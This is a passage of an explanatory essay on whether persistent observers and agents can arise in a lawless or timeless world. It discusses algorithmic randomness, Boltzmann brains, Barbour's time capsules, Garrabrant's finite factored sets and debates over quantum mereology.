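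Calude and Svozil then ask how common random worlds are. If all infinite binary sequences are equally likely, the world's sequence is random with probability one, meaning that no program can shorten any initial stretch of it by more than a fixed number of bits. An observer sees only a finite stretch, so they also consider the first 10<sup>82</sup> digits, one for each atom in the universe by their estimate. The chance that a program could shorten this stretch by even a small fixed fraction is practically zero. They conclude that every pattern anyone could check in such a world is spurious, and that the laws of science are merely "syntactical correlations", or regularities in the arrangement of symbols. Such laws would be local and not universal, though they stress that the laws can still be useful and give insight into the world.

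The definition is hard to apply from inside a world. Every finite string occurs somewhere in an infinite random sequence, so on a literal reading every regularity ever observed is spurious. Calude and Svozil avoid this result by looking at where a pattern comes from. They compare two worlds. The Champernowne world lists all binary strings in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11 and so on. The digits of the Chaitin world encode the probability that a universal computer will halt when it runs a random program, and no algorithm can generate them all. Every finite string appears equally often in both worlds. But Calude and Svozil count the correlations in the Champernowne world as genuine, because a program generates them, and those in the Chaitin world as spurious. They add that no observer could decide in a finite time which world they are in. On this reading, an observer could never be sure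 that any pattern was spurious.

### How much chance can save

The counting argument for Kolmogorov complexity gives observers a better test. Fewer than one string in 2<sup>20</sup>, or less than one in a million, can be shortened by more than twenty bits. So if someone shortens a record by that much, in a language chosen before seeing it, either the record did not come from fair coin tosses or an event with a chance below one in a million has occurred.

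Searching through many patterns does not weaken this test, because the description has to include which pattern it uses. An analyst who tries a thousand rules and keeps the best one needs about ten bits to identify it.

Van der Waerden's patterns fail the test. There are sixteen ways to choose three equally spaced positions among nine, so it takes four bits to specify where the run is and one more to specify whether it consists of 0s or 1s. The description can then leave out three digits, which is a net loss of two bits. For a run of six in 1,132 digits, the description needs about eighteen bits to specify the run and leaves out only six digits. The theorem guarantees such a pattern in every string of the given length, so finding one does not distinguish the actual data from other possible data. No encoding could use these patterns to shorten every string, because there are fewer shorter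 descriptions than strings.

Calude and Longo use the same counting argument to show that most strings are random and few can be compressed. They take a typical file compressor, which reduces files to about 86.4% of their original length. The probability that a random string of 2,048 bits can be shortened by that much is below 10<sup>−82</sup>. But ordinary files do shrink by this much, so their contents cannot be the product of fair coin tosses.

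This also weakens the argument for a lawless universe. Giving all sequences equal probability amounts to assuming that coin tosses produced the world. The world would then almost certainly be random, but records of it would almost certainly be incompressible too. Actual records can be compressed. Astronomers, for example, can replace long tables of planetary positions with a few equations and starting values, plus small corrections. Calude and Svozil themselves say that one cannot lightly dismiss the non-random sequences, although their total probability is zero.

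### Laws seen from outside and from inside

Some readers of shminux's first post doubted that a universe without preset laws was possible. One gave the example of a uniform distribution over strings of length n. Such a universe would be chaotic, the reader argued, but that phrase is a short and orderly description of it, and probabilistic laws are still laws. This is true of the distribution, but describing the particular string that makes up the world would still take about n bits.

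A short description can also fit the actual string and still be a law only from outside the universe, as when a short computation produces a universe that looks random. In the computer-generated version of shminux's universe, for example, a short program and its starting value reproduce all 1,024 numbers exactly, yet their spectrum was as flat as that of pure noise.

The Champernowne world shows that an observer's chance of finding a law also depends on the observer's size and position. An observer who sees the sequence from the first digit can soon guess the rule. Far along the sequence, though, the listed strings are a million digits long. An observer there who can store only a thousand digits will nearly always see a piece of a single string. Most such pieces look like coin tosses, so this observer has almost no chance of finding the world's very short law.

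### Usable regularities

Even a large saving applies only to data that someone already has. An infinite random sequence contains orderly stretches of every length, and one commenter suggested that we might live in one of them, much as Boltzmann brains would exist in a brief fluctuation. If so, the order would probably break down immediately. Of the stretches that have followed a rule so far, only half follow it for one more digit, and fewer than one in a million for the next twenty. Calude and Svozil accept this consequence, writing that observers who last long enough will see many of their accepted laws refuted.

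Each correct prediction of a new digit therefore doubles the odds in favour of a real rule over pure chance. If an observer starts with odds of a million to one against the rule, forty correct predictions in a row bring the odds to about a million to one in its favour. No evidence can change the mind of someone who is certain from the start that the world is random. Anyone less certain can learn from the predictions, provided that the rule was fixed before the new digits appeared and could have failed. In the sorted universe, the rule could not have failed.

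A usable regularity, then, is one that an observer can find in the available data and that keeps correctly predicting data not used to find it. This standard admits more regularities in random worlds than Calude and Longo's definition does. In a world of fair coin tosses, the share of 1s among the next 10,000 digits will fall between 49% and 51% about nineteen times out of twenty. This regularity supports a reliable prediction, but because it appears in random data, it is spurious by their definition if a stable frequency counts as a correlation. The physicist Franz Exner, whom Calude and Svozil cite, suggested in 1908 that all supposedly exact laws are regularities of this kind and become more certain as they cover more individual events.

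shminux's idea therefore succeeds to a small extent. A world of pure chance does give its inhabitants laws about averages. But these laws are the same for every long stretch of the sequence, and what an observer has seen in one stretch gives no further information about the next.

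## Persistence without time

When shminux assumes that we are persistent features of the world, "persistent" cannot mean lasting through time, because the argument has not yet introduced time. A timeless alternative is to call a structure persistent if it recurs or holds across some ordering of the world's parts, temporal or not. Something other than time then has to supply the ordering. The definition must also rule out Boltzmann brains, which shminux contrasts with persistent features.

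### Boltzmann brains

*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) traces the idea of Boltzmann brains to Ludwig Boltzmann. The laws of motion for particles work equally well in either direction of time, yet entropy grows in only one. To reconcile these facts, Boltzmann suggested that the observable universe arose as a chance fluctuation from a state of higher entropy. Arthur Eddington pointed out that a much smaller fluctuation could produce an observer who exists briefly and has one coherent thought. Small fluctuations are also far more common, because the probability of a fluctuation that lowers entropy by ΔS falls roughly as e<sup>−ΔS</sup> (Boddy, Carroll and Pollack, *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum*, 2015). A brief observer of this kind, called a Boltzmann brain, would be full of memories of a past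 that never happened. Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo later argued that some models of the universe predict exponentially more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers.

A demon that knew the order of events could recognise a Boltzmann brain by looking at the moment before, when there was no brain. Without a time order, the demon has only configurations (complete arrangements of everything in the world) and does not know which comes next. In one of these configurations, a Boltzmann brain may be exactly like the brain of a living person.

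Its surroundings would usually be different, however. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate whether an external world exists at all, and in the course of the debate Müller suggests a test based on correlation. An ordinary person's memories match the streets and people nearby, so describing the brain and its surroundings together takes fewer bits than describing them separately. Müller gives a formula for this in terms of entropy, and the same reasoning works for Kolmogorov complexity. If A is the brain and B its surroundings, the saving is

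K(A) + K(B) − K(A, B).

If someone correctly remembers a hundred independent yes-or-no facts about their surroundings, the saving is about a hundred bits. For nearly all Boltzmann brains the saving is close to zero, because their surroundings are random and unrelated to their memories.

The test uses no time order, but it requires a division between the brain and everything else. It can also miss larger fluctuations. Sean Carroll points out in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) that in a randomly fluctuating universe we would have no evidence against our having fluctuated into existence together with our local surroundings. A fluctuation that produced a furnished room could include a brain whose memories matched the furniture. The demon could still detect this fluctuation by looking outside the room, where everything would almost certainly be close to equilibrium. Only a fluctuation that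 filled the whole world would pass the test everywhere.

People inside the world cannot rely on the test, because a Boltzmann brain might falsely remember having passed it. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (Rovelli and Wolpert, 2024) replies to the claim that we are probably Boltzmann brains.

1. The claim combines present data with laws of motion that are the same in both directions of time. These imply that entropy was probably higher in the past, just as it will be in the future, so the present is the low point of a fluctuation.
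2. But we know the laws only through records of earlier observations, since data from a single moment are compatible with any law of motion.
3. All known processes that produce reliable records depend on entropy having increased before the present.
4. Anyone who trusts the records must therefore reject the fluctuation, and anyone who distrusts them has no reason to believe the laws used in step 1.

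Rovelli and Wolpert accept that this does not prove the hypothesis false, and that no data about the present alone could. shminux was therefore right to list our persistence as an assumption. The assumption leaves out time, but the usual reason for believing it is that our records are reliable, and on Rovelli and Wolpert's account this depends on entropy having grown over time.

### Records without a past

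The physicist Julian Barbour argues in *The End of Time* (1999) that time does not exist, and tries to explain why it seems to. He starts from attempts to apply quantum theory to gravity. In ordinary quantum theory, the Schrödinger equation uses an operator Ĥ to give the rate at which a state ψ changes. The corresponding equation for the whole universe, the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, is Ĥψ = 0, which has no time variable. Barbour concludes that the possible configurations of the universe all exist and are equally real, and that no history connects them.

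Barbour attributes our impression of a history to configurations he calls time capsules. *The End of Time?*, Butterfield's review of Barbour's book, defines a time capsule as any instantaneous configuration that encodes the appearance of a history. Fossils, tree rings and memories all contribute to this appearance. Barbour explains even the perception of motion by what exists at a single instant. When someone watches a kingfisher fly across a pond, he argues, the brain contains several slightly different pictures of the bird at once, and together they produce the impression of flight.

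An equation without time can produce something that looks like a record. When a radioactive nucleus emits an alpha particle into a cloud chamber, the particle leaves a straight track of ionised atoms, even though its quantum wave spreads equally in all directions. In 1929–30 Nevill Mott and Werner Heisenberg explained these tracks with a wave function that does not depend on time. It gives relatively high amplitude, and so relatively high probability, to arrangements in which the ionised atoms lie almost in a line with the nucleus. Such an arrangement looks like a record of the particle's motion. Barbour hopes that the Wheeler–DeWitt equation similarly gives relatively high probability to time capsules.

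Butterfield notes that Mott's result requires special conditions, including an orderly, low-entropy starting state and waves that move only outwards. Barbour hopes that records will arise generally, but gives no argument that the universe meets such conditions. *Records Theory* (2007) also objects that Barbour has no concrete mathematical model linking time capsules to distinctive places in the space of configurations. Butterfield mentions, though, that two groups of physicists had recently built simple models that give Barbour some hope.

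Even if the equation favours time capsules, this may not rule out Boltzmann brains, which also contain traces of a past that never happened. Barbour could answer that a time capsule needs many records that agree with one another, whereas nothing outside a lone Boltzmann brain agrees with its memories. This is Müller's correlation test again, and large fluctuations can still pass it. False memories do not distinguish Boltzmann brains from time capsules either, because no memory in Barbour's universe comes from an actual past. *On the Conceptual Issues Surrounding the Notion of Relational Bohmian Dynamics* (2016) describes his records as suggestive similarities between configurations that have no real link.

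Boddy and colleagues present an argument that poses a problem for Barbour. They use the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory to argue that Boltzmann brains need not appear in the nearly empty space that our universe is approaching. That space can settle into a stationary quantum state, in which nothing changes over time. The state may give some amplitude to a configuration containing a brain, but this amplitude only determines the probability of finding a brain if somebody made a measurement. Observers are physical systems out of equilibrium, and no process in the stationary state brings one into existence.

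If the same reasoning applies to the universe as a whole, Barbour's static state contains no ordinary observers either. Barbour could reply that a configuration needs only some amplitude to be real. But then every configuration that contains a Boltzmann brain and has some amplitude is real too, so he again needs to show that the quantum state strongly favours configurations without one.

### Recurrence along an ordering

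A single configuration may be too little to show persistence. Suppose the demon's description covers many configurations, and a structure counts as persistent if it appears in several neighbouring ones. The ordering then determines which configurations are neighbours. If a structure appears in ten configurations out of a thousand, it lasts for ten steps in an ordering that puts those ten side by side, but never for more than one step in an ordering that separates them all.

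If the demon may use any ordering, a persistent structure is just one that occurs more than once. Boltzmann brains would then count as persistent, because fluctuations in a universe that stays near equilibrium forever reproduce the same memories and observations infinitely often, as Rovelli and Wolpert point out. The same freedom to choose an order let shminux find a constantly increasing quantity in a list of random numbers.

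One natural restriction is to place similar configurations next to each other. This often works for a shuffled film, but it can fail even in simple cases. Five successive frames of a glider in the Game of Life cover one full cycle, and each frame differs from the next in four cells. But the first and third frames also differ in four cells, so the order 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 is as smooth as the true order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Similarity also doesn't determine the direction, since the reversed film is just as smooth.

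The rule of the Game of Life settles both questions, because it turns frame 1 into frame 2 but not frame 2 into frame 1. A demon without the rule could look for the ordering that gives the whole collection its shortest description. It would find the rule in the process if the collection were large enough for the rule to save more bits than it takes to state. The world's regularities would then determine the order. However, the argument would introduce a law before persistence, whereas shminux's version introduces laws last.

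Barbour uses records instead. One configuration records another if, by the usual laws, some of its details would be effects of the other. A rock containing a fossil records the living animal, but the animal does not record the rock in the same way. Butterfield explains that records can arrange configurations in a line, but seldom in only one. The evidence at a crime scene may show who committed the murder without showing how often the murderer breathed, so configurations with different numbers of breaths fit equally well into the same place in the line. Barbour compares the result to a glass tube filled with grains of sand, in which the grains in any section represent configurations that imply nearly the same history, but no single sequence connects them. His definition of a record also relies on the usual dynamical laws to determine what would have caused what.

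Even if there is a real order of events, records might not match it. In 1981 John Bell described, without endorsing it, a universe whose history jumps between unrelated configurations. Each new configuration contains memories of a smooth past, so nobody inside notices the jumps. A person could appear from the records to have persisted, even if the configuration just before was an empty desert and the one just after was a cloud of gas.

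In the debate with Müller, McQueen raises a similar problem for a world made only of observers' states. The simplest version of Müller's theory represents each state as a string of 0s and 1s, and the next state adds one digit. Each state therefore has exactly one past. The string 0110, for example, can only have followed 0, 01 and 011. But it has two possible successors, 01100 and 01101, and both exist. In one state a reader goes on to the next sentence, in another the reader returns to the previous one, and in a third the reader throws the paper away. McQueen argues that nothing in the states themselves joins one sequence of them into a persisting self. Müller replies that the theory needs only the probability of each next state and can do without a self. This reply avoids the objection, but it leaves the theory relying on a notion of "next" that it does not explain.

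### An order derived from independence

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, derives an order from probabilities. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already shown how to infer causal order from statistics, but his method starts from a given list of variables. Garrabrant starts from a finite set S of possible worlds, each with a probability, and considers every variable that one can define on S. The theory uses five definitions:

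- A partition of S divides it into non-overlapping parts that together cover it. It corresponds to a question about the world, with one part for each answer.
- A factorization of S is a set of such questions, called factors, each with at least two possible answers. Every combination of answers fits exactly one world.
- The history of X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle the answer to X.
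- X and Y are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- X comes before Y if h(Y) contains every factor in h(X), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains at least one more.

In the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant suggests thinking of the factors as independent sources of randomness. If someone tosses two coins, the result of the first toss depends on one source and the total number of heads depends on both, so the first result comes strictly before the total.

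For a worked example, take two independent bits, X and Z. X is 1 with probability 0.3 and Z is 1 with probability 0.1. Let Y = X xor Z, which means that Y is 1 if exactly one of X and Z is 1. Y then equals X except when Z is 1, so it resembles a record of X with an error rate of 10%. The joint probabilities of X and Y are:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
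| X = 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

This table shows that X and Y are related, but it does not directly show which is the original and which is the record. Pearl's method cannot determine this from these two variables alone, because "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" both fit any such table.

Garrabrant's method also includes a third variable, V = X xor Y, which is 1 when X and Y differ. The probability that V is 1 is the sum of the two cells where X and Y differ, 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10.

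X is independent of V because X and V are both 1 only when X = 1 and Y = 0, which has probability 0.03 = 0.30 × 0.10. Y is not independent of V because Y and V are both 1 only when X = 0 and Y = 1, which has probability 0.07, whereas independence would require 0.34 × 0.10 = 0.034.

If the independence of X and V is no accident, they are orthogonal, and the order follows:

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(V).
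2. X and V are orthogonal, so no factor in h(X) is in h(V). All of h(X) must then be in h(Y).
3. By the same reasoning with X and V exchanged, all of h(V) is in h(Y).
4. V can take two values, so h(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X).
5. So h(X) ⊂ h(Y), and X comes strictly before Y.

V is the original bit Z, which also comes before Y. Neither X nor Z comes before the other. The derivation does not use a clock, a direction of time or the formula that produced Y.

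This gives the demon another way to recognise a false memory. If Y is a memory of X, even an unreliable one, X comes before Y. If a fluctuation produced Y independently of X, the two are orthogonal, and X does not come before Y.

### What the derived order presupposes

The method needs a set S of more than one possible world. If S contains only the actual world, every question has a single answer, every history is empty and nothing comes strictly before anything else. The demon could estimate probabilities by counting cases within the actual world, such as 10,000 pairs of bits, but it would first have to decide which parts of the world are repetitions of the same situation.

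It also needs a factorization, and there are usually several. A set of four worlds has four factorizations, and a set of eight has 1,681. In the example, a factorization into Y and V would make X depend on both factors, so Y would come before X. But Y and V are not independent in the table, which rules out this factorization. We can therefore use the probabilities to choose the factorization, if the independence they show reflects the underlying structure.

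Sometimes it does not. If X were a fair bit, with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.3, Y would be independent of V as well. V would then have to be orthogonal to both X and Y. Because X and Y together determine V, its history would be empty, which is impossible for a variable that can take two values, so no factored set would fit. Garrabrant notes a similar failure when all four worlds are equally likely. The results cover only finite sets, and Garrabrant leaves open how to extend the theory to infinite sets and continuous time.

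The derived order also differs slightly from clock order, because the answer to a less detailed question never comes later than the answer to a more detailed one. Whether it rained at all in a month comes no later than the full daily record of rain, although nobody can be sure of a dry month until its last day. Garrabrant regards this as useful for embedded agents because an agent's rough model of what its action will do can come before the action, and the detailed effects can come after it. This avoids a causal loop in which the effects cause the action.

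A perfect copy causes a different problem for persistence. Garrabrant treats variables with the same information content as the same variable. If Y always equalled X, the two would define the same partition and neither would come strictly before the other. A structure that never changed would therefore occupy only one place in the order. In the example, X persists into a distinct Y only because Z occasionally introduces an error. This requirement is reasonable for living things, which always change a little, but it makes the order depend on new randomness entering the world.

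### The view that agency requires time

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that agency cannot be understood without time. Their theory concerns living systems, which produce the parts they need to keep producing parts. A cell's enzymes help make its membrane and its other enzymes, while the membrane keeps the enzymes together. These parts act, wear out and need replacing at different rates. An organism is therefore a continuing cycle of repair, and a single configuration shows at most one stage of it.

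In a self-producing system, the same thing is sometimes the producer and sometimes the product. López-Díaz and Gershenson also draw on a logical argument by the biologist Francisco Varela, who claimed in 1975 that nobody can grasp both roles at once, only as an alternation between them. They conclude that such a system is "not fully intelligible outside temporal unfolding". On their account, agency begins when a system of this kind anticipates possible futures and uses what it anticipates to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings.

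A derived, non-temporal order could resolve part of this by supplying the stages that the alternation Varela described needs. In such an order, "the enzymes make the membrane and the membrane preserves the enzymes" can describe a series in which earlier enzymes contribute to a later membrane, which protects still later enzymes. It cannot describe just two items, because nothing can come strictly before itself.

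A substitute for duration is harder to find. Garrabrant's order can place one stage before another but does not give the distance between them, and the theory of López-Díaz and Gershenson depends on some parts wearing out faster than others. The demon could perhaps compare speeds by counting, for instance fifty replacements of an enzyme for every renewal of the membrane. That would give the ratio of the two speeds without a universal clock, but only after the demon had recognised many successive versions as the same kind of part. Butterfield has a similar worry about Barbour's instants, and asks whether anyone could feel deep grief for only a second.

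López-Díaz and Gershenson also deny that persistence is enough for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep or regain a stable state, but a designer sets the thermostat's target, while the cell maintains the conditions for its own survival. If they are right, shminux's premise that some persistent structures are agents depends on rates of decay and repair, and so on at least some measure of duration, before the argument has derived either.

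## Dividing the world into parts without space or matter

An agent is a part of the world, so the demon needs parts before it can find agents. People usually use space to divide the world into parts. For example, a cat is the matter inside a certain moving region. Because shminux's argument has not introduced space or matter, the demon needs another way to divide the world. Physicists study an exact version of this problem called quantum mereology (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). They start from a quantum description of the whole world and ask whether it determines how the world divides into parts.

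### One state, many divisions

Quantum theory describes a system by a state vector, a list of numbers called amplitudes. State vectors belong to a Hilbert space, which has one dimension for each amplitude. The smallest system is a qubit, which has one amplitude for the state 0 and one for the state 1. The square of an amplitude's size is the probability that a measurement finds the corresponding state.

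Two qubits together have four amplitudes, a, b, c and d, for the states 00, 01, 10 and 11. If each qubit has its own state vector, every amplitude of the pair is the product of one amplitude from each qubit, so ad = bc. If ad ≠ bc, the qubits are entangled, meaning that the pair has a state vector but neither qubit has one of its own.

Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, ask the question in reverse. Suppose someone hands us a four-dimensional space and does not tell us which qubits it came from. To divide it into two qubits, we can choose four perpendicular vectors of length one, e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>4</sub>, and label them 00, 01, 10 and 11. The labels define a tensor product structure, a division of the state space of the whole into state spaces of parts. But we could first turn e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>4</sub> through an angle θ in their own plane, which gives

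f<sub>1</sub> = cos θ e<sub>1</sub> + sin θ e<sub>4</sub> and f<sub>4</sub> = −sin θ e<sub>1</sub> + cos θ e<sub>4</sub>,

and then label f<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub>, e<sub>3</sub> and f<sub>4</sub> as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Under the new labels, the vector e<sub>1</sub> has the amplitudes a = cos θ, b = c = 0 and d = −sin θ, so ad − bc = −sin θ cos θ. In the first division e<sub>1</sub> was a state of two separate qubits. In the new one it is entangled, and the entanglement grows steadily as θ goes from 0° to 45°. Every angle in that range gives a different division, so there are infinitely many.

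Specifying one division of a four-dimensional space into two qubits takes nine numbers. A general rotation of the space takes fifteen, ignoring an overall factor that has no physical effect. Six of these only rotate the state spaces of the individual qubits, which doesn't change the division, leaving nine. For ten qubits, the same count gives 1,048,545 numbers.

The other ingredient is the Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how the state changes. It has its own set of perpendicular vectors, normally one for each energy the system can have. The amplitude along each of these vectors is like an arrow that turns at a speed proportional to the energy and keeps the same length. No other vectors are special until somebody chooses how to divide the world into parts, so until then a description of the world consists of a list of energies and a list of amplitudes. The example used below is a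 world with the energies 0, 1, 3 and 5 and four amplitudes of ½.

Carroll and Singh have defended Hilbert-space fundamentalism, the thesis that a description of this kind is complete and that space, particles and observers all follow from it. The thesis assumes far less than ordinary physics, but more than shminux does, because it takes quantum theory and a particular Hamiltonian for granted.

### Carroll and Singh's procedure

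Carroll and Singh look for a division in which at least one part behaves roughly like a classical object. They call this part the system and the rest its environment.

1. Fix the sizes. If the whole space has D dimensions, choose d<sub>A</sub> for the system and d<sub>B</sub> for the environment so that d<sub>A</sub>d<sub>B</sub> = D. The environment is usually much larger.
2. Generate candidates. Start from any division and rotate it in every possible way. In each candidate, the Hamiltonian splits into a term for the system, a term for the environment and a term for their interaction. The same Hamiltonian splits differently in different candidates.
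3. Test for robustness. A classical object has pointer states, such as being at a definite place, that its surroundings do not disturb much. Start the system in such a state, unentangled with the environment, and calculate how fast entanglement grows. An entropy measures it, which is zero when the system has a state vector of its own.
4. Test for predictability. The interaction term singles out a quantity of the system that acts like position. Start with a nearly definite value of it and calculate how fast the value spreads. A second entropy measures the spread.
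5. Take the larger of the two entropies for each candidate, and choose the candidate for which it is smallest. A division then cannot make up for a bad result on one test with a good result on the other.

Robustness is rare because, with a typical Hamiltonian and a typical division, a system that starts out unentangled soon becomes about as entangled with its environment as it can be. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, Schrödinger's cat would then split into a number of branches that grows exponentially with its number of atoms, rather than into one living and one dead cat.

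Most Hamiltonians have no division with robust and predictable parts. The procedure still returns a best candidate division for them, but that division contains nothing like a cat. The existence of classical parts is therefore a strong condition on the world, and shminux thinks the same of internal predictability.

The procedure also depends on time. Both tests measure how fast something happens, and both begin with an unentangled system, which Carroll and Singh justify by the low entropy of the early universe. The Hamiltonian supplies the time evolution, and the procedure does not derive it. *Causality from the spectrum* (Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues, 2026) points out that searches of this kind take causal order as given. It tries to derive that order by dividing up a process matrix, a mathematical object that describes how local operations can affect one another without assuming which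 comes first. In timeless theories like the one Barbour starts from, a constraint replaces the Hamiltonian. *On the Tensorial Structure of General Covariant Quantum Systems* (Carral, Garay and Vidotto) also considers this case, and warns that letting the Hamiltonian determine the parts can have questionable consequences.

### Parts from a list of energies

Loizeau and Sels (2024), in *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum*, use even less information, ignoring the state and working only with the energies of the whole. If two parts do not interact, every energy of the whole is an energy of one part plus an energy of the other. They therefore look for two shorter lists of numbers such that adding each number in one to each number in the other matches the energies of the whole as closely as possible.

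A system with energies 0, 1, 3 and 4 divides exactly into two qubits, one with energies 0 and 1 and the other with energies 0 and 3. If the energies are 0, 1, 3 and 5, no exact division exists, and the best fit is a qubit with energies 0 and 1.5 and another with energies −0.25 and 3.25. Their sums are −0.25, 1.25, 3.25 and 4.75, each off by a quarter of a unit. A weak interaction between the qubits accounts for the difference, raising the energy by a quarter when they are in the same state and lowering it by a quarter when they are in different states.

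Because this method does not have to follow any state through time, it can handle about twenty qubits, a space of roughly a million dimensions. Loizeau and Sels say Carroll and Singh's calculations were limited to about thirty dimensions. When Loizeau and Sels applied the method to random Hamiltonians, the largest mismatch shrank exponentially as the system grew, so even a system with a random Hamiltonian can be divided into two nearly independent halves.

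They also estimate the number of parts from the energies. In a world of many parts with only local interactions, a histogram of the energies is close to a bell curve, and the difference is roughly proportional to one over the number of parts. One could in principle count the parts inside a closed box by heating it, measuring its energy at each temperature and calculating the histogram from these measurements. If the histogram were exactly bell-shaped, no division into elementary parts would stand out.

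Random Hamiltonians thus pass Loizeau and Sels's test, although typical Hamiltonians fail Carroll and Singh's. The tests use different criteria. Two halves that hardly interact stay unentangled, but they also gain almost no information about each other. An agent that models its surroundings has to interact with them, so minimizing interaction tends to favour the wrong parts for the demon's purpose. Carroll and Singh's test suits agents better because it allows a strong interaction as long as the pointer states survive it.

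Fields (2018) argues in *Consistent quantum mechanics admits no mereotopology* that interacting parts cannot form a consistent partition of a Hilbert space. That argument concerns exact parts, whose boundaries keep each part's properties separate from everything else at all times. Carroll and Singh need their parts to stay separate only approximately.

### Stoica's objection

Even a good test may not pick out only one division. The physicist Cristi Stoica argues this in a series of papers beginning with *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021). For divisions based on the Hamiltonian, the argument is as follows.

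1. Suppose that a division T passes some test relative to the Hamiltonian H. The test may refer only to relations between the two, because no other vectors are special.
2. Rotating H and T together leaves all their relations as they were. The rotated division therefore passes the test relative to the rotated Hamiltonian.
3. Some rotations commute with H, which means that they leave it unchanged. Rotating T in such a way gives a division that passes the same test relative to the same H.
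4. Some of these rotations do change T. With ten qubits, at least 1,024 independent parameters describe the rotations that leave H unchanged. At most eleven of those parameters can belong to a commuting family of rotations that also leaves T unchanged.
5. The new division is physically different from the old one, since some states are entangled in one and unentangled in the other.
6. So the test does not select a single division.

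Time evolution is a rotation that leaves H unchanged. A world with energies 0, 1, 3 and 5 can be divided into two qubits by labelling its energy vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11. If all four amplitudes are ½, then ad = bc = ¼ and the qubits are unentangled. After π units of time, the arrows have made 0, 1, 3 and 5 half-turns, so the amplitudes are ½, −½, −½ and −½. This gives ad = −¼ and bc = ¼, and the qubits are as entangled as two qubits can be. If the last energy is 4 instead of 5, the last arrow makes two full turns, ad and bc stay equal, and no entanglement appears, as expected for parts that do not interact.

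Stoica (2026), in *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism*, turns this into a shorter argument. Under Hilbert-space fundamentalism, two descriptions that differ only by a rotation describe the same reality. Time evolution is a rotation that takes the state now to the state later and leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged. The descriptions of the world now and later therefore describe the same reality, so the thesis allows no change. In the example, the energies and the sizes of the amplitudes are the same at both times. Only the signs differ, and without a division into parts the signs mean nothing, since reversing the vector that represents an energy also reverses the sign of its amplitude.

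A defender could partly answer this objection by pointing out that the demon describes the whole history at once and does not need to know which moment is now. If it uses a division that time evolution has rotated, it finds the same events in the same order with the clock set differently. In the two-qubit example, every rival division that Stoica's argument produces differs only in this way. But with ten qubits, the rivals form a family with at least 1,013 parameters, and shifting the clock accounts for only one of them. The others correspond to different starting conditions under the same law, and most of them describe different histories.

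### The observer and the apple

Stoica also applies the objection to knowledge. The example in *What makes you an observer?* (2025) is an observer who believes there is a red apple on the kitchen table.

1. Suppose that structure determines everything about the world.
2. Physicists identify positions and momenta with certain operators. Infinitely many other sets of operators stand in the same relations to one another and to the Hamiltonian.
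3. Under some of these sets, the world contains the same pattern in the observer's brain, but the apple is green, or there is no apple.
4. Structure gives no reason to prefer any set. If they all count equally, the observer's belief contains no information about the apple.
5. Observers do know things about their surroundings, so the first premise is false.

Stoica concludes that the things that stand in relations have an intrinsic nature, which structure leaves out and which makes observers sentient.

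The third step is the weakest. Stoica suggests that a rotation could leave the operators of the observer's particles unchanged and change only those outside. But if such a rotation preserves the Hamiltonian, it must also preserve every outside quantity that appears in the interaction with the observer. It therefore cannot change anything about the apple that would ever affect the observer.

Stoica also suggests rotating the observer, so that a different subsystem has the same brain pattern. This avoids the difficulty, but the argument then resembles the Boltzmann brain argument. Its conclusion depends on giving every set of operators equal weight. Müller's correlation test would instead favour divisions in which memories match their surroundings. Such a test is compatible with Hilbert-space fundamentalism, but the thesis alone gives no reason to use it.

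### The exchange of 2025 and 2026

Several physicists had thought that a 2019 theorem by Cotler, Penington and Ranard settled the matter. It concerns Hamiltonians that have a division into parts in which each interaction involves only a few parts. Almost all of these Hamiltonians have only one such division, up to equivalence, provided that at least one of them does. Numerical tests support this condition, but nobody had proved it in general.

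*On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio, 2025) explains why the theorem does not contradict Stoica. Two divisions are "equivalent" if the Hamiltonian has the same form in both, but the state of the world may still be entangled in one and not in the other. Anyone who used entanglement to infer which parts are close together in space could therefore get a different geometry from each division.

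They then argue that Stoica claimed too much, because the Hamiltonian and the state together can single out one division. Their proof assumes that all energies are different and that the state has a nonzero amplitude along every energy vector. The small example meets both conditions.

1. Apply the Hamiltonian H to the state ψ once, twice and three times. In the example, the four vectors ψ, Hψ, H²ψ and H³ψ point in independent directions, so every vector in the space is a combination of them. The coefficients of the combination act as an address for the vector, and the address uses only H and ψ.
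2. Make a list that gives, for every address, how entangled each part should be with the rest.
3. Two divisions that fit the whole list agree about which vectors are unentangled. This is enough to make them the same division.
4. So at most one division fits the list.

Soulas and colleagues present this as a proof of principle. The list is infinite and has little direct physical meaning, and most lists do not correspond to any division into parts. The number of parts and their dimensions must also be known beforehand. Soulas and colleagues call this undesirable in a theory that should explain where parts come from.

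Stoica replied in March 2026, in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, that the 2021 theorem rules out a unique structure only if the structure both follows from H and ψ by a rule that treats all times alike and can register change. One entry in the list is the entanglement of ψ itself, which is zero at the start of the example. If the demon applies the same list after π units of time, it gets a new division in which the state is again unentangled, so entanglement never changes under this method. To avoid this, the demon would have to use the division from one chosen moment forever, or adjust the list over time by exactly the right amount. Stoica regards both as putting the division in by hand.

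His second objection is that the list already contains the division it is used to derive. One can start with any division, write down how entangled each vector is under that division, and then "derive" the division from the list. He writes that one could claim to derive the electron's mass in the same way, by fixing its value.

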